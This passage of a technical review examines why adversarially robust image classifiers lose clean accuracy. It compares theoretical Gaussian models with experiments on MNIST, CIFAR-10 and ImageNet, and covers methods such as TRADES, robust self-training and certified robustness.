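Robustness to small perturbations does not reduce clean accuracy on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the drop reaches almost 13 points. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images recovered 5 of those points but lowered robust accuracy by 4 points.

The loss of standard accuracy also depended on the size of the training set. With few examples, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but the benefit shrank as the training set grew and eventually became a loss. Taheri and colleagues' exact predictions for linear classifiers show a similar pattern under an ℓ∞ budget. Tsipras and colleagues also saw the pattern under ℓ2 budgets. A balanced Gaussian mixture produces the loss with large training sets only if some directions are noisier than others, as they are in photographs.

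They also trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s. The standard classifier used even pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. This resembles the soft-thresholding of the robust Bayes classifier. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier even more robust than the adversarially trained one. However, some of the standard classifier's small weights may have come from chance correlations in a finite sample, which more data would remove.

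### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain useful features that a small perturbation can reverse. They chose a new class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network predicted that class, and relabeled the image to match. To a person, the result looks like the original picture with the wrong label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

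They chose the target class either at random or by a fixed rule that assigns every image of one class to the same other class. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into broad classes such as dogs and birds.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
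| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the stricter test. With random labels, the perturbation might add a faint robust feature of the new class, and Goh found that a learner can gain a little accuracy this way. Under the fixed rule, the visible content of each class is always paired with the same wrong label, so a network that relied on it would do worse than chance on the test set.

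Tsipras and colleagues' Gaussian model reproduces this ordering. In the 10,000-feature example, the perturbation can give the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the target class. With unlimited data, training on the original labels gives a standard accuracy of 99.95%. Training on random new labels gives 99.9%, because the robust feature x₁ then carries no information. Training with all labels reversed gives 99.4%, because the learner uses x₁ the wrong way round.

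In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Standard training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, so standard training doesn't always produce a fragile one.

These experiments show that non-robust features help networks classify images, but not that a classifier needs such features to be accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution where standard training picks up non-robust features even though another classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Some adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data.

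### Images of different classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in image classification. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The next table gives the smallest distances they found, excluding a few duplicated or very noisy images.

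| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than 2ε, so an adversary can't make two of these images from different classes identical. This remains true on MNIST at the larger budget of 0.3.

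They then proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest point of class i)/r

and predict the class with the smallest value. A point of the correct class starts with a value of 0 for that class and at least 2 for every other. Moving the point by less than r changes each value by less than 1, so the correct class still has the smallest value. The classifier is therefore always right, with or without an attack of that size. The functions are also smooth in the sense that none can change faster than 1/r per unit of distance, a property called local Lipschitzness.

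### What a finite dataset can show

The theorem concerns all possible images in each class, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. A learner doesn't have access to all possible images, and even when classes are far apart, a new image may be closer to another class's training examples than to those of its own class.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They argue that if the true classes do come close together somewhere, the close images must be rare, because none appear in the test sets. They therefore expect that high accuracy and robustness are possible on those test sets. They also trained networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, as evidence that a network can represent such a classifier.

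However, a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' Gaussian model would pass the same distance test. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the 10,000-feature model, where the budget is ε = 0.06. Two examples from opposite classes differ in each weak feature by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of √2, and their ℓ∞ distance is the largest of these 10,000 differences. Even the closest such pair is about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the budget. The distance rule would therefore make no errors on these 50,000 examples, even under attack. But on new examples, any classifier with 99% standard accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

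Accuracy and robustness may conflict even if a test set has no close pairs of examples from different classes. In high dimension, an attacked example can be far from every sampled point and still be more typical of the other class than of its own.

Yang and colleagues also point out that the trade-off theorem requires a budget at least as large as the distance between the class means, while the usual image budgets are much smaller than the distance between classes. But the theorem uses the gap between class averages in each weak feature, while the image measurements use the gap between individual data points. In the example, the first gap is 0.06 and the second is at least 4.4. A fair comparison would measure both in the same way.

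The two sides reach opposite conclusions because they assume different things about the true distribution:

- For a conflict that survives unlimited data, the robust features must leave some labels uncertain, and the non-robust features must help resolve them. Gaussian clouds usually satisfy this because they overlap everywhere.
- For no conflict, nearly all of the probability in each class must lie more than 2ε from the other classes. The separation needn't be perfect, since a small overlap would cause only a small error.

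Human vision is the main evidence for the second assumption, because people easily recognize slightly perturbed images. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people make more mistakes than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. This evidence is also weaker at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that perturbations of that size could confuse people.

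### Why robust networks still lose accuracy

If a good classifier exists, something must prevent training from producing it. Yang and colleagues compared several training methods on smoothness and on the gap between training and test accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of these methods, TRADES, which splits the robust error into the standard error and the boundary error and trains on a loss with a separate term for each. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031 and a ten-step attack. The last column estimates how fast the network's outputs can change near a test image.

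| Training method | Clean training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 94.9% | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 98.9% | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |

The most robust networks were the smoothest, but smoothness alone didn't guarantee high robust accuracy. The network trained with the gradient penalty was almost as smooth as the adversarially trained one but had half its robust accuracy.

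Adversarial training classified nearly all clean training images correctly and lost accuracy only on new images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict arises because current methods generalize poorly. High training accuracy doesn't prove this, because a learner can fit its attacked training examples even when the distribution makes robustness impossible, as in the earlier Gaussian case with 300 examples in 500 dimensions.

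Better evidence comes from changing the training method without adding data. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES on SVHN from 54.4% to 62.4% at one setting. It also raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.0%, compared with 96.7% for standard training with dropout. Part of the original loss in clean accuracy was therefore avoidable. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped TRADES much less, and its clean accuracy of 86.4% was still more than 7 points below that of standard training.

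The conflict did not appear on MNIST at ε = 0.1. A larger network trained with TRADES reached 99.6% clean accuracy and 98.7% robust accuracy, while standard training reached 99.5% clean and 86.0% robust.

Frei and colleagues' results on Gaussian clusters support the general idea that training can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists, but they concern standard training. The question here is why training explicitly for robustness reduces clean accuracy.

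### A conflict that comes from limited data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding correctly labeled perturbed examples can increase standard error even when the true rule is perfectly accurate and robust. They study linear regression without noise, with more weights than examples, where the learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits its data.

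Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training example has input (0, 0, 1). The learner finds the third weight and sets the other two to zero. A second example, with input (1, 1, 0) and the correct output, shows that the first two weights add up to 1. The solution with the smallest norm splits this evenly, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1), which improves the first weight but makes the second one wrong. If the input coordinates are uncorrelated, and the first has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. One more example that separates the two weights would reduce the error to zero.

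The extra example increases the test error because the learner minimizes the length of the weight vector, while the test error depends on the variance of each input. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra correct examples can't increase the standard error when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances. An ℓ2 adversary also creates no conflict for balanced Gaussian classes with isotropic noise, because the best standard and robust classifiers are the same. In the regression problem, by contrast, a perfect rule exists for any variances, but the learner has too little data to find it.

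On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in standard accuracy shrank as the training set grew, and they suggest that it would vanish with unlimited data. This appears to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who saw the drop emerge as data increased. Both could be right if the drop first grows and then shrinks, as Chen and colleagues proved for weak adversaries under a linear loss. Neither experiment used more data than its dataset contains, so any claim about unlimited data is an extrapolation.

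Robust self-training, the label-guessing method that Carmon and colleagues used, is a more direct test of the data explanation. For the noiseless regression problem with unlimited unlabeled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the resulting model's standard error is no higher than that of the model that guessed the labels, and that its robust error equals its standard error. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

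| Training method | Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images reduced the loss in accuracy from 7.9 points to 4.6 when each robust network was compared with a standard one trained on the same images. A shortage of data therefore explains part of the loss, but these results don't show whether still more images would eliminate the rest.

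Whether robust training lowers standard accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. When the attacker could rotate and shift the images, robust training raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### Does a lesson from Gaussian data transfer

Hayes gives an example of behavior on Gaussian data that doesn't carry over to images. In a 100-dimensional mixture with a mean of 1 and unit noise in every coordinate, a linear classifier trained with the linear, cross-entropy or hinge loss reached perfect clean accuracy even when the training adversary's budget was four times the mean. At ten times the mean, the linear and cross-entropy losses still gave 80% to 90% accuracy, while accuracy under the hinge loss swung between 0% and 100% during training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with budgets of 127/255 or 255/255 never exceeded 10%, the accuracy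 of random guessing.

At a budget of 127/255, the adversary can turn any picture almost uniformly gray, leaving a network little to learn. The Gaussian adversary can also make the classes identical, but the linear classifier still succeeds because its weights are positive more than half the time. Its success also depends on the symmetry of the Gaussian model. If both class means are on the same side of the origin, training with the linear loss can't learn the offset that the classifier needs.

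Hayes makes no claim about the robustness of the final classifier and says the results don't contradict work on the trade-off. The experiment also changes the data and the type of classifier together, so we can't tell which one causes the difference. The experiment gives a good reason to test each Gaussian prediction separately, but it provides little evidence about the accuracy conflict at ordinary budgets.

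### Gaussian structure in learned representations

Photographs don't follow a Gaussian mixture in pixel space, but a network's internal representations of them might. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, use this idea to certify that a prediction can't change under small ℓ2 perturbations. An encoder turns the image into a vector. The classifier then fits a Gaussian to each class and picks the most probable class.

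They derive a radius around the encoder's output within which the classifier's prediction can't change. For two classes with the same isotropic noise, this radius is exactly the distance to the linear boundary. If a small change to the image changes the encoder's output by at most L times as much, dividing the radius by L gives a certified radius for the original image.

The representation needn't be exactly Gaussian. If its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the fitted mixture, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most κ, certified accuracy falls by at most √(κ/2). In high dimension, small divergences in each coordinate can add up to a large possible loss. If the representation's 128 coordinates were independent and each contributed a divergence of just 0.01, the total would be 1.28 and the bound would allow a loss of 80 percentage points. The proof also does not use the labels,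 so the bound limits how often predictions stop being stable but does not show that the stable ones are correct.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues froze an encoder that other researchers had trained for robustness and added layers to it. They trained these layers with a loss that favors equal noise in every direction and, for ImageNet, penalizes departures from a Gaussian shape. The study therefore doesn't show that pretrained representations are naturally Gaussian. After the training, every class passed a test for normal skewness and tails, but this doesn't establish a small divergence from a Gaussian, because distributions can differ in other ways.

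On CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues' classifier had a clean accuracy of 90.1%. Its reported certified accuracy was 84.5% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and 78.2% at 0.5, where the best earlier method in their comparison had 60.2%. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 45.7% at a budget of 1, while a much slower method had 67.0%. The certificates depend on L, which they estimate by sampling. If the estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large, so the certified accuracies aren't strict guarantees.

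### How much accuracy robust networks lose now

Researchers are still trying to remove the conflict through better training. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that some training images near the decision boundary contribute little to robustness. Perturbing these images less improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy. Their method also uses a second loss term, which encourages the model's prediction for a blend of two attacked versions of an image to match the blend of its predictions for the clean versions.

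They justify the second idea with Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, where order √d unlabeled examples can close the gap between standard and robust learning. This result concerns sample size, so it doesn't address a conflict caused by the distribution. It also needs new independent examples, but in practice methods of this kind use altered copies of the training images, which would add no information about the class mean in the Gaussian model.

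The gains are small for large networks. The next table compares the method with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using AutoAttack.

| Network | Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Robust Alignment | 83.7% | 47.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial training | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Robust Alignment | 87.5% | 51.8% |

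Raghunathan and colleagues report 95.2% accuracy for standard training of the larger network, so the loss is still almost 8 points when training uses only CIFAR-10 data.

The best robust networks lose less standard accuracy, but they still lose some. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network has a standard accuracy of 93.7%, which is 1.5 points below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and 2.7 points below the same ordinary network trained with 500,000 extra images. The true loss is probably larger, because an ordinary network with as many parameters and training images as theirs would be a stronger baseline.
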